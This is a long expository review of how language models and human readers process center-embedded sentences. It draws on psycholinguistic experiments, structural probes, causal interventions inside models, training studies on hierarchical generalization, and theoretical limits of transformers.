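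Simpler sentences provide better evidence. In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002), Fernanda Ferreira, Karl Bailey and Vittoria Ferraro argued that people often settle for an interpretation that only roughly matches the sentence. For example, after "The dog was bitten by the man", some people report that the dog did the biting. Psychologists call this "good enough" processing.

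Ferreira tested the idea in 2003 by playing sentences to people and asking who did the action or who was affected by it. Cutter, Paterson and Filik summarize the results in *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*. People were about 96 percent accurate when the actor came first, as in "The man bit the dog", whether or not the event was plausible. When the order was reversed, as in passives, they were about 86 percent accurate for plausible events and 72 percent for implausible ones. Plausibility therefore mattered mainly when the structure was harder, much as it did for the models in CenterBench.

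Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the test with somewhat different questions. The 72 people they analyzed were right 88 percent of the time about plausible sentences and 79 percent about implausible ones such as "The angler was caught by the fish". This time the effect of plausibility did not clearly depend on whether the sentence was active or passive. Christianson and colleagues propose that such errors arise because people process a sentence in two ways at once. They work out its grammatical structure while also guessing its meaning from the words and what usually happens, and they sometimes rely on the guess when the two disagree.

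These plausibility gaps of 9 and 14 points come from adult native speakers tested on sentences of about seven words with no embedding, and nobody concludes that those speakers lacked the grammar of the English passive. A similar gap in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant grammar. Claude's gap of 37.9 points at depth 6 is considerably larger, but the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

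Psychologists also disagree about when the human errors arise. In *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) reviewed two decades of research and found 21 studies that directly tested the main claims of good-enough processing theory in healthy adults, with mixed results. In 2018, Markus Bader and Michael Meng proposed that people parse these sentences correctly but make mistakes when they have to answer questions from a fragile memory of them. In their experiment, people judged very accurately whether a sentence was plausible, which they could not have done if they had understood "The man was bitten by the dog" and "The dog was bitten by the man" as the same event.

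Cutter and colleagues tested comprehension by measuring how long people took to read the next sentence, rather than by asking who did what. Their 120 participants read, for instance, "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", followed by a sentence in which either the peasant or the king rode home. Anyone who had misread the first sentence should have had less trouble with the king riding back to his castle. Reading times showed no sign of this, so people seemed to understand the passive version the same way as "It was the peasant that executed the king".

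The same distinction could matter for language models, because CenterBench measures only their answers to questions. A model might match the nouns and verbs correctly as it processes the sentence, but plausibility might then influence which noun or verb it retrieves for the answer. The reading experiment would be easy to adapt to test this. After "The king that the peasant executed had ruled for years", a model that has correctly processed who died should assign a lower probability to the king riding home than to the peasant riding home. Researchers could measure this without asking the model a question.

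## What the inner workings of models show about syntax

Correct answers alone cannot show how a model handles a nested sentence. New test sentences might rule out one shortcut, such as counting nouns backward, but a critic could usually think of another that fits all the results so far. Looking inside the model provides a different kind of evidence.

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates while processing a text. Researchers can record all of them in any model whose parameters are public. They train probes on these activations to test whether the model contains certain information. To test whether the model uses that information, they carry out interventions, in which they change some of the activations partway through the calculation and see what happens to the output.

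### Reading a sentence tree from activations

The probes for grammaticality give a single verdict on each sentence. A structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, tries to recover the whole tree of grammatical links between words. Take this center-embedded sentence:

- Cats that dogs chase meow.

"Cats" links to "meow" as its subject. "Chase" links to "cats" because the relative clause describes the cats. "Dogs" links to "chase" as its subject, and "that" links to "chase" as its object. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them.

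| | cats | that | dogs | chase | meow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| that | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dogs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| chase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| meow | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

"Meow" is next to "chase" in the sentence and at the opposite end from "cats", but in the tree it is two links from "chase" and only one from "cats". Recovering these tree distances requires knowing more than the order of the words.

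The probe works in five steps:

1. Run the sentence through the model and record the activations for each word at one layer. For word *i*, this gives a long list of numbers, *hᵢ*.
2. Multiply each list by a matrix *B*, which turns it into a new list that is usually shorter. *B* is the same for every word and every sentence.
3. Calculate the squared distance between each pair of new lists, by subtracting one from the other, squaring each of the differences and adding them up: *D*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖².
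4. Adjust *B*, but not the language model, until these squared distances are as close as possible to the tree distances in sentences that people have annotated by hand.
5. For a new sentence, link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on. Skip any link that would close a loop, and stop when all the words are connected.

The probe squares the distances because squared distances can fit a tree exactly. Suppose *B* produced these lists:

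- cats: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- meow: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- chase: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- that: (0, 1, 1, 0)
- dogs: (0, 1, 0, 1)

"Dogs" and "meow" differ by 1 in three places, so their squared distance is 3, as in the table. The other nine pairs also match. Unsquared distances could not match the table, because "cats", "that" and "dogs" are each 1 from "chase" and 2 from one another. "Chase" would have to lie halfway between every two of them, which is impossible.

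### What broke the probes

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on activations from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and the older model BERT, using nearly 12,000 sentences of web text. They then tested whether the probes could find the links between subjects and verbs in sentences with one to three nested clauses, such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves".

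The innermost subject and verb in these sentences are always next to each other, like "fox" and "protects", but the probes found this link less often as the number of nested clauses grew. They also did no better than the same calculation on the raw activations, without *B*. Within a single sentence, the probes were more accurate on the inner pairs than on the outer ones, which are farther apart. In the example, eight words separate "mouse" from "moves". Both depth and distance made links harder to find, but distance mattered more.

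Distance between a subject and its verb caused errors even without nesting. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower once the subject was three words from its verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", a probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and it parsed sentences of this kind wrongly more often than correctly.

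The probes made more of these errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. Agreement tests usually show the opposite effect, with more errors when the attractor differs in number from the subject. A probe has to identify the verb's subject, and the wrong noun is easier to mistake for the subject when it also agrees with the verb.

These failures do not show that the models lack the structure. Even GPT-2 usually preferred the right verb after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet", so a model can have the information it needs even when a probe cannot find it. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the probes' training text were between neighboring words, which may have taught the probes to favor neighbors. They also suggest that a model might store structure in a form no single matrix can read, or might sometimes get the structure wrong.

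A word's predictability had little effect on the probes' performance in ordinary text. This is some evidence that the probes did not rely on familiar word combinations, although earlier research found that structural probes generalize poorly to nonsense sentences.

### How many dimensions the activations occupy

Researchers can also measure how complex activations are, without looking for any particular tree. A thread wound through a room passes through three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the thread, locates any point on it. Similarly, a model may represent each sentence with thousands of numbers, but the representations of a set of sentences may vary in far fewer independent ways.

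*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each sentence's representation and its two nearest neighbors. If the representations are spread evenly in *d* dimensions, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−*d*) of them, which is half in one dimension, a quarter in two and about one in a thousand in ten.

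They compared pairs of sentences with the same words:

- Right-branching: The politicians advised the potters that were waiting.
- Center-embedded: The potters that the politicians advised were waiting.

In six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the center-embedded sentences had a higher dimension than the right-branching ones from the early layers until roughly the middle of the model. The dimension for ordinary text peaks there, and earlier research associates this peak with the deepest processing of language. After the peak, the right-branching sentences had the higher dimension in four of the models, and the two kinds of sentence had similar dimensions in the other two.

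Baroni and colleagues think the reversal may come from measuring activations only at the last word, which is inside the relative clause in the right-branching sentences but not in the center-embedded ones. In a separate comparison, sentences with clauses nested using "that" had a higher dimension than sentences with clauses joined by "and", and this difference lasted through the later layers.

The models evidently process the two word orders differently, at similar stages. But a higher dimension does not show that a model has matched the potters with "were waiting". Part of the difference may reflect how unusual the sentences are, since the center-embedded ones had higher surprisal in every model and earlier research found that dimension is related to surprisal.

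### Information that a model contains but does not use

Activations contain information about which words are in the sentence, so a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to parse the sentence from the words alone, even if the model does not parse it. A probe that only multiplies the activations by one matrix has little capacity to do this. Comparing its results with those from raw activations, as Diego-Simón and colleagues did, helps show how much of the result comes from training the probe.

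Even if the information comes from the model, the model might not use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that some information that could be read from small models trained on nested brackets had no causal role in the models' answers. Nested brackets close in the reverse of the order in which they open, just as the verbs in a center-embedded sentence come in the reverse order of their subjects.

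They then trained a two-layer transformer on simple agreement sentences with up to three attractors, and it was over 99 percent accurate. In three of four training runs, blocking a single attention connection, from the verb's position back to the subject, reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, the level of guessing. In the fourth run, some of the information took a different route. This result shows that the models depended on information about the subject, which a successful probe alone would not show.

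### Changing the number of a subject

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) ran a test like the one Millière suggested on Pythia-1b, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They copied some activations from a run on "The keys to the cabinet" into a run on "The key to the cabinet" to see whether the model would switch from "is" to "are".

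They measured a model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verbs. Before the intervention, the average was 3.48 in favor of the verb that agreed with the subject, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1. Copying the activations of just 18 neurons and one attention head changed it to −2.29, or about 10 to 1 in favor of the other verb. If the subject itself had been different, the preference would have been −3.48, so the intervention had 83 percent of the effect of changing the subject:

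(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 0.83

In a second test, the researchers replaced the same activations with their averages over many sentences, which removes information about whether a particular subject is singular or plural. The preference for the correct verb fell to 0.76, or about 2 to 1.

Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb. The other eight neurons then make each verb form more or less likely, although some work against the correct form. Nearly all of the head's effect depends on one direction in its 256-dimensional output.

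The researchers found these components using sentences with prepositional phrases, but they also worked when an object relative clause came between the subject and its verb, as in "The cat the dog chased meowed". Copying the activations had 80 percent of the effect of changing the subject in these sentences, and 82 percent in a sample of 80 sentences from Wikipedia. A rule that applied only to nouns after "to" could not explain these results.

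The 18 neurons and one head are only part of the mechanism. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand, found a second head that carried a weaker signal, and report that the circuit failed when they added an adverb to the sentences. It is also unclear how the attention head selects the subject from among the other nouns. The test with relative clauses used the outer verb, which comes after the inner subject already has its verb, but GPT-2 and Chinchilla performed worst at the inner verb, when two subjects still lacked verbs.

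Similar interventions are possible in larger models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes agreement experiments on six models, the largest of which is a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Some of the sentence openings had a relative clause, as in "The key that guards the cabinets".

### One mechanism for several constructions

Relative clauses contain one kind of filler-gap dependency. Another occurs in "It was the boy that the man liked", which is complete, whereas "It was clear that the man liked" still needs an object. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) asked whether models use the same mechanism for seven filler-gap constructions, including questions and relative clauses.

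They looked for a direction *a* in the activations that distinguishes sentences with a filler-gap dependency from those without one. If *b* is the activation in the sentence they want to change and *s* is the activation in a sentence of the other kind, the new activation is

*b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*)*a*

where *a* has length 1. This replaces the part of *b* that lies along *a* and leaves the rest alone. For example, if *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (2, 5) and *s* is (7, 1), the new activation is (7, 5).

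The researchers adjusted *a* until the change made the model continue one sentence as if it were the other. They then tested the same direction on constructions they had not used to find it. A direction learned from sentences like "I know who the man liked" could make the model treat "It was clear that the man liked" as complete, making a full stop more likely and an object less likely.

The directions transferred between constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They had much less effect on subject-verb agreement and little effect on a comparison between verbs like "ran" and "liked". An object is more likely to follow "liked" than "ran", but no earlier phrase serves as the object in this comparison. The interventions therefore did more than make full stops generally more likely.

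The results are less encouraging for center embedding. Relative clauses shared less with the other constructions, although they were the most common of the seven. Directions from sentences with one clause also transferred only weakly to sentences with two. They worked on the opening words, mostly stopped working at the first verb, and partly recovered by the last verb.

All the test sentences also had nearly the same word order, with "the man liked" or something similar just before the word to be predicted, so Lidz and Howitt's objection that such constructions look too much alike has some merit here. The experiment is evidence that several constructions share a mechanism, but not that the mechanism works equally well at every level of nesting.

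### Moving a relative clause inside a model

Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (October 2026) reported that the Yale linguist Tom McCoy had compared the symbolic structure in language models to a pointillist painting, whose pattern appears only from a distance. The news item does not name the study, but its author and subject match *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026).

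The researchers asked how a list of numbers can record who did what. Adding up one list per word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. They tested a possible solution that Paul Smolensky, one of the researchers, proposed in 1990. It gives each word and each grammatical position its own list, multiplies every number in a word's list by every number in its position's list, and adds up the results for the whole sentence.

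For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" be (3, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). "Dogs chase cats" gives the same columns in the opposite order. The researchers also allow one transformation of the whole grid, so the pattern may not be visible in the model's numbers.

They fitted formulas of this kind to the activations of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on six tasks, including turning active sentences into passives. When they replaced the activations for the input with the formula's output, the model's accuracy fell by at most about 2.4 percentage points on each task.

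They also used the formula to edit sentences inside the model. To move a relative clause, they subtracted the representation of its words in their old positions and added the same words in new ones. In their examples, the clause moved from the object to the subject, which turns a right-branching sentence into a center-embedded one. The model's task was to put the sentence into the present tense, so it sometimes had to change the number of the verb in the relative clause to match its new subject. In 95.8 percent of cases, it responded as if it had been given the center-embedded sentence.

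This is some of the best evidence that a language model uses grammatical position when it processes a center-embedded sentence. Edits usually worked when they followed the sentence's grammatical structure and usually failed when they followed only word order. The formula also worked for combinations of word and position that the researchers had not used to fit it, so the model had a general way of combining words with positions, not just a separate record for each combination.

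Futrell and Mahowald similarly say that models represent the kinds of structure linguists propose, but in a continuous geometric form. The match in GPT-OSS was imperfect, with an average success rate of 90.3 percent across 31 types of edit. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models only approximate a symbolic system.

Other activations fit word order better than syntax. The researchers examined seven models' activations at the full stop after a sentence. These activations captured much of the sentence, but word positions counted from its beginning and end described them better than grammatical positions did. A model may therefore use grammatical structure in one part of its calculation and store something closer to a list of words in another.

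The researchers also had to supply the list of possible positions themselves. Any such list covers nesting only up to some depth, so a good fit does not show whether the model could handle deeper nesting.

### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

An intervention can change the output in the expected way without revealing how the model normally works. The altered activations may be unlike any that ordinary text produces, and they may affect the verb through a part of the model that is usually inactive.

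*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests for this problem by adding such a pathway to existing models, including GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The added pathway does nothing on ordinary test sentences, such as "The keys near the cabinet", so the models' decisions stay the same. The researchers then intervene with the pathway on and again with it off. If the intervention succeeds only when the pathway is on, it works through a mechanism the model does not use for those sentences.

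Another risk is that a method that learns which activations to change will learn to produce any output the researcher wants. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) checks for this by keeping the sentences the same but replacing the target words with arbitrary ones. An intervention that has found real grammatical structure should not carry over to these targets.

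The experiment by Yao and colleagues is less vulnerable to the first problem than a method that searches for a direction, because it copied activations from ordinary sentences. The combination was still artificial, since most of the model was processing a singular subject while a few components held activations for a plural one. Their test with averaged activations provides separate support because it weakened the model's normal behavior instead of producing a new one.

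### Comparing models with the brain

A model could use grammatical structure and still organize sentences differently from a person. In one brain-imaging experiment, 30 people read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences had nearly the same words in different roles, such as a cameraman and a director trading places. The researchers measured how similar the brain activity was for each pair of sentences, then compared this with the pair's similarity in several computer models.

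Transformers matched the brain's language areas poorly on the sentence pairs with many words in common, with an average correlation of −0.045, where 0 means no relationship. A simple average of word meanings, which ignores word order, did worse, at −0.204. A system that kept separate lists for the person acting, the thing acted on and other roles matched best, at 0.070. The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar.

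People's judgments showed a smaller difference. When 502 volunteers rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, the correlation with their ratings for the same pairs was 0.639 for the transformers and 0.698 for the system with separate roles. The brain recordings were much noisier than these ratings, which is partly why all the correlations with brain activity were so low.

The experiment did not test center embedding, because every sentence had a single clause in the active voice. It also compared whole representations, so word meanings can outweigh a small part that records who did what. The researchers think some features of the transformers' representations probably encode sentence structure. In fact, the system that best matched the brain relied on GPT-4, itself a transformer, to label the role of each phrase.

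## How training leads models to hierarchical rules, and what limits them

Interventions can show that a trained model uses grammatical structure, but not how it learned to. A commercial model's training text is too large and varied for anyone to tell which sentences led it to learn a rule. Researchers therefore train small models from scratch on artificial English, where they control every sentence, and observe which rule a model learns when the text is consistent with more than one.

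### The question-formation test

English turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "can", to the front. Two rules would explain most of the questions people hear:

- Linear rule: move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Hierarchical rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause.

The linear and hierarchical rules both turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?", because the first auxiliary is also the main one. They give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", which has center-embedding of depth 1 because a relative clause comes between the subject and its verb. The linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

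Chomsky used such questions to argue that children are born with a preference for hierarchical rules, since they learn the hierarchical rule even though they may never hear a question that distinguishes it from the linear one. The test puts a network in the same position by training it only on questions that fit both rules. The network then has to form questions on which the rules conflict. It will get 100 percent of these right if it has learned the hierarchical rule and 0 percent if it has learned the linear one.

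McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, gave the test to recurrent networks. They also trained the networks to copy statements, including center-embedded ones such as "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", so that a clause after the subject would not be entirely new. The training data left out only the questions formed from these center-embedded statements. They trained six network designs on each of two versions of English, repeating each combination 100 times with different random starting values.

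LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, nearly always moved the first auxiliary, and so did GRUs, a second type, when they had no attention mechanism. GRUs with attention strongly preferred to move the main auxiliary. All six designs moved the main auxiliary more often when the auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects ("does" or "do" instead of "can" or "will"), which gives a learner another clue to the structure. Chance also mattered, as one LSTM with attention scored almost perfectly while most others of the same design scored very low.

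The networks that followed the linear rule still had the information they needed. A simple classifier could identify the main auxiliary from an LSTM's internal summary of the sentence. McCoy and colleagues concluded that these networks had wrongly inferred that the task was to move the first auxiliary.

Petty and Frank later found that transformers generalize by linear rules (*Transformers Generalize Linearly*, 2021). They suggested that transformers do well on grammar tests because they train on so much text, not because their design favors hierarchical rules.

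### Predicting every word

In 2023 Murty and colleagues found that transformers could learn the hierarchical rule after all if training continued long after they had mastered the training sentences. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues traced the disagreement with earlier studies to what the models were trained to predict. The earlier studies gave a network the statement and trained it to produce only the question, whereas Murty and colleagues trained transformers to predict every word, including those of the statement.

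Ahuja and colleagues compared five training methods on five tasks, using transformers with up to 25 million parameters. Only next-word prediction led to high accuracy on new sentences in all five tasks. On English questions, it averaged about 75 percent over five runs, with some runs at 100 percent and others well below. No other method averaged above 60 percent on that task at any model size tested. GRUs also learned the hierarchical rule when trained to predict every word, so the transformer's design cannot be the whole explanation.

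Ahuja and colleagues suspected that predicting every word favors the hierarchical rule because a hierarchical grammar is the simplest account of the text as a whole, even if the linear rule is simpler for questions alone. They tested this with the agreement experiment that Futrell and Mahowald cite. In its training text, a noun could come between a subject and its verb only if both nouns were singular or both were plural, so the verb always agreed with the nearest noun as well as with the subject. Ahuja and colleagues wrote four grammars for a text with 120 types of sentence. They scored each grammar in much the way Katzir recommends, by adding its length to the surprisal of the data, with a lower total being better.

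| Grammar | Length | Surprisal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 | 639 | 1,006 |
| Verb agrees with nearest noun | 619 | 616 | 1,235 |
| List of all the sentence types | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 |
| Any type of word after any other | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 |

The transformers followed the hierarchical grammar, which has the lowest sum, and chose the right verb in nearly all of the new sentences. A learner that only reduced surprisal should have ended up with something like the list, which has the lowest surprisal. When the text had only 12 sentence types, the grammar that allows any order had the lowest sum, and the models showed no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules.

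These results count against Katzir's claim that ordinary training does not favor short rules. However, they come from only two texts, and the calculations depend on how one measures a grammar's length, although the hierarchical grammar ranked above the linear one under every version of that measure the researchers tried. The explanation also doesn't account for why models usually learn the linear rule first.

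Ahuja and colleagues found that the hierarchical and linear rules can coexist in one model. Partway through training, a model answered 30 percent of the new questions correctly. Switching off some of its attention heads left a smaller network that answered them all correctly, and switching off others left one that always followed the linear rule. The researchers could usually recover both networks until the end of training, even as the full model came to follow the hierarchical rule more often. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the training set of 100,000, they could no longer find a network that followed the linear rule.

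A model that sometimes makes linear errors may therefore also contain a complete hierarchical rule. This is an example of the unreliable knowledge that Futrell and Mahowald describe.

### Center-embedded sentences in the training text

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested which sentences lead a model to one rule or the other. They kept the 50,000 ambiguous questions and varied the statements the model had to copy. Some statements were right-branching, like the one about the dogs that do wait, and others were center-embedded, like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing. They trained models on each mixture with 50 different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of its examples. Every model mastered the kinds of question it had trained on, but results on new questions differed greatly between models.

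| Statements to copy | Results on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | No run learned the hierarchical rule |
| All right-branching | About 25 percent correct, as if guessing among the four auxiliaries |
| 99 percent right-branching, 1 percent center-embedded | 0 percent correct, so the models followed the linear rule |
| 10 percent right-branching, 90 percent center-embedded | Stable runs ended near either 0 or 100 percent |
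| 1 percent right-branching, 99 percent center-embedded | Much less likely to be hierarchical than with no right-branching statements |
| All center-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

When 1 percent of the training statements were center-embedded, the models seem to have learned that a clause can follow a subject. This let them apply a rule to such sentences, but they applied the linear one. When all 50,000 statements were center-embedded, replacing 500 of them with right-branching ones noticeably weakened the models' preference for the hierarchical rule.

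Mixtures also made training unstable. In some runs, accuracy on the new questions swung until the end of training, while accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. Every run that settled did so on one rule or the other. Two models with the same design and training text could therefore follow opposite rules, and testing them on familiar sentences would not reveal the difference.

The variety of center-embedded statements in the training data mattered as well as their proportion. When all of these statements shared a few structures, models applied the hierarchical rule to those structures but performed at chance on very different ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and models reliably learned the general rule with 50 or more.

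Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to how well neighboring words predict the verb. In a right-branching sentence, the main verb comes right after its subject, so a model can predict the verb's form from which words tend to follow which. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", the word before "do" is "confuse", which doesn't show whether the main subject is plural, and the nearest noun, "newt", is singular. A model relying on word sequences would need a different pattern for each clause length, but the subject predicts the verb's form at any length. Tracking the subject therefore lowers surprisal in these sentences, as it did for "The keys that the man holds are".

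This explains the question task well, but it fits a second task less well. In that task, the models changed past-tense sentences into the present tense, choosing between verb forms like "smile" and "smiles". In training, the nearest noun always had the same number as the subject, even in center-embedded sentences such as "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", so agreeing with the nearest noun always produced the right verb form. Still, as the share of center-embedded sentences rose from 5 to 50 percent, the models in most runs came to make the verb agree with the subject, even in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are here", where the two nouns differ in number.

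Clauses like "that unlock the cabinets" had a stronger effect in this task than clauses like "that the bear uses", even though the first kind can leave a noun with the right number directly before the main verb. Something besides the failure of neighboring words to predict the verb's number must therefore contribute to the effect.

These proportions may not apply to real English, because the models had a vocabulary of 72 words and were trained on only a few constructions. According to *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), earlier studies found that training on natural text gives transformers a bias toward hierarchical rules, though such text mixes the two kinds of sentence. The more lasting limitation is depth of embedding. McCoy and colleagues designed an artificial English that never places one relative clause inside another, and Qin and colleagues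 built their questions and statements with the same rules. A model can learn the hierarchical rule from such sentences without having to keep track of three subjects that still need verbs, as the rat sentence requires.

### Learning deeper structures

Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2023) trained transformers on much deeper structures, using artificial grammars with seven levels. The rules replace each symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, until only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain. The strings are often more than 200 digits long. A short run of digits could belong to many different phrases, so working out the structure requires the whole string. One grammar can probably generate more than 10⁸⁰ strings, far too many to memorize.

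Transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 learned to complete such strings correctly most of the time, provided that their attention could use the distance between tokens. Their training data contained only the digits, not the phrases. But a linear probe on one such model, trained on the hardest grammar, identified the phrase each digit belonged to with 93 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on the level. The same kind of probe reached 45 to 71 percent on an untrained network.

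Allen-Zhu and Li compare the models' internals to dynamic programming, a standard parsing method that solves small parts of a problem, stores the results and combines them. For "the rat the cat killed", it would first record "the rat" and "the cat" as noun phrases, then combine "the cat" with "killed" to make a relative clause, and then combine that clause with "the rat" to make a larger noun phrase. At each step, the method has to find the stored result for the part immediately to the left.

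The trained models had something like both the storage and the lookup. Information about a phrase was available at its last digit, and attention from the end of one phrase tended to go to the end of the phrase before it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not test whether changing these activations would change the output. Models whose attention depended only on distance, and so could not target the ends of phrases, also learned the grammars well, so the attention pattern may not be essential.

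*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that store phrase types in a form a linear probe can read. Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that trained transformers store phrase types this way, but how ordinary training leads to such a solution remains an open question.

In a side experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li put errors into some of the training strings. The models learned to continue a correct beginning correctly and a faulty beginning with more faults, as if switching between two modes. Web text also mixes careful and careless writing. Chinchilla became much better at nested agreement after Lampinen put a few correct sentences in its prompt, and these may have worked partly by switching it into the careful mode.

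All the strings in these experiments had the same seven levels, and no phrase could contain another phrase of its own type. So the experiments show that a transformer can learn a deep structure, but not that it can handle structures deeper than those in its training text. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, tested for that ability in a tiny non-transformer network, a grid of cells that each respond only to their neighbors. It learned to recognize well-formed arithmetic expressions of up to 12 symbols, most of them with little or no nesting.

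The network then handled flat expressions of 1,000 symbols without error, but failed on purely nested ones from depth 2 onward. When about 30 percent of the training expressions had depths of 2 to 4, the same design succeeded up to depth 10 but did somewhat worse on long expressions. A small transformer showed the same trade-off. If language models behave similarly, the scarcity of depth-2 sentences in ordinary text could limit them well before their design does.

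### What the theorems rule out

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that some transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot check nested brackets of unlimited depth. His strongest theorem assumes that the number of layers and heads stays fixed as strings grow without limit, and that the model uses hard attention, in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position.

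The proof fixes part of the input so that the model's answer doesn't depend on most of the rest. Hahn showed that, in a long string whose first fifth is opening brackets and last fifth is closing brackets, one can set a small share of the remaining brackets so that they attract nearly all the attention. The model's answer then depends on at most *c* of the brackets that are still free to vary, where *c* depends on the model but not on the length of the string. In a long enough string, the other free brackets can determine whether the string is correct, so the model must get some strings wrong.

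The theorem does not predict failure at depth 3, because it applies only to strings that are "sufficiently" long for a given model. A string of 1,000 brackets built in this way starts with 200 opening brackets, whereas "The rat the cat the dog the boy owned chased killed ate the malt" has depth 3 and only 14 words. If *c* is 14 or more for a model, the theorem does not restrict how that model treats this sentence.

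Word order matters too. Hahn's brackets can open and close in any valid order, whereas the rat sentence has all its nouns before its verbs. Hahn points out that hard attention can check whether a string of any length consists of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. One head finds the string's length, and others check for a *b* in the first half or an *a* in the second. The same approach could in principle check agreement in sentences like the one about the rat, with each verb attending to the noun in the mirror-image position.

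Hahn's result is weaker for real transformers, which use soft attention that spreads over many positions. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) explains that when a single symbol can decide the answer, the probabilities the model gives to the two answers both approach one half as strings get longer. The model can still favor the correct answer by a small margin. Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that determines without error whether a string has an odd number of 1s, the task mentioned earlier that transformers rarely learn. They also showed that layer normalization, a standard step that rescales activations, can bring the probability of the correct answer as close to 1 as one likes.

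If nesting has a maximum depth, the difficulty largely disappears. In 2021 Shunyu Yao and colleagues proved that transformers can recognize and generate nested brackets up to any fixed depth, given suitable assumptions about the number of layers, numerical precision, the type of attention and how the model encodes positions. For example, a transformer could use one layer for each level of nesting. In the rat sentence, the first layer could match "dog" with "chased", the second could ignore that pair and match "cat" with "killed", and the third could match "rat" with "ate". By this method, 12 layers would be enough for depth 11.

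A proof that a suitable transformer exists does not establish whether training will find it, as Boman (2026) stresses in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*. He adds that a model's failures do not show that its design makes success impossible. For center embedding, he proposes testing trained models at depths they did not encounter in training, with sentence openings such as "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", where the next verb should be "was", not "were".

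### Writing out the steps

The theorems about a fixed number of layers apply to a single pass through the model. When a model writes out intermediate steps, it adds each new token to its input and runs again, so longer output allows more step-by-step calculation. Boman cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that writing intermediate steps increases the range of problems a transformer can solve. The size of the increase depends on how many steps the model may write and on its design.

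A model that writes out its reasoning could simplify a nested sentence one clause at a time. Given the rat sentence, it could write down "the dog chased the cat" and then copy the sentence without that clause, leaving "the rat the cat killed ate the malt", which has depth 1. Repeating the step would leave "the rat ate the malt". A model that could reliably find the innermost clause and copy the rest could handle any depth that fit in its input, even if it could not match all the nouns and verbs in one pass. Claude's plausibility gap on CenterBench's easy questions is much smaller with reasoning, as one would expect if it did something like this.

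The extra power does not guarantee that a model will learn the right procedure. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on written-out solutions to problems that contain smaller problems. The models did well on solutions of familiar length, but their accuracy collapsed on solutions only modestly longer. Because all the earlier steps stayed visible, a model could learn a shortcut, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in training.

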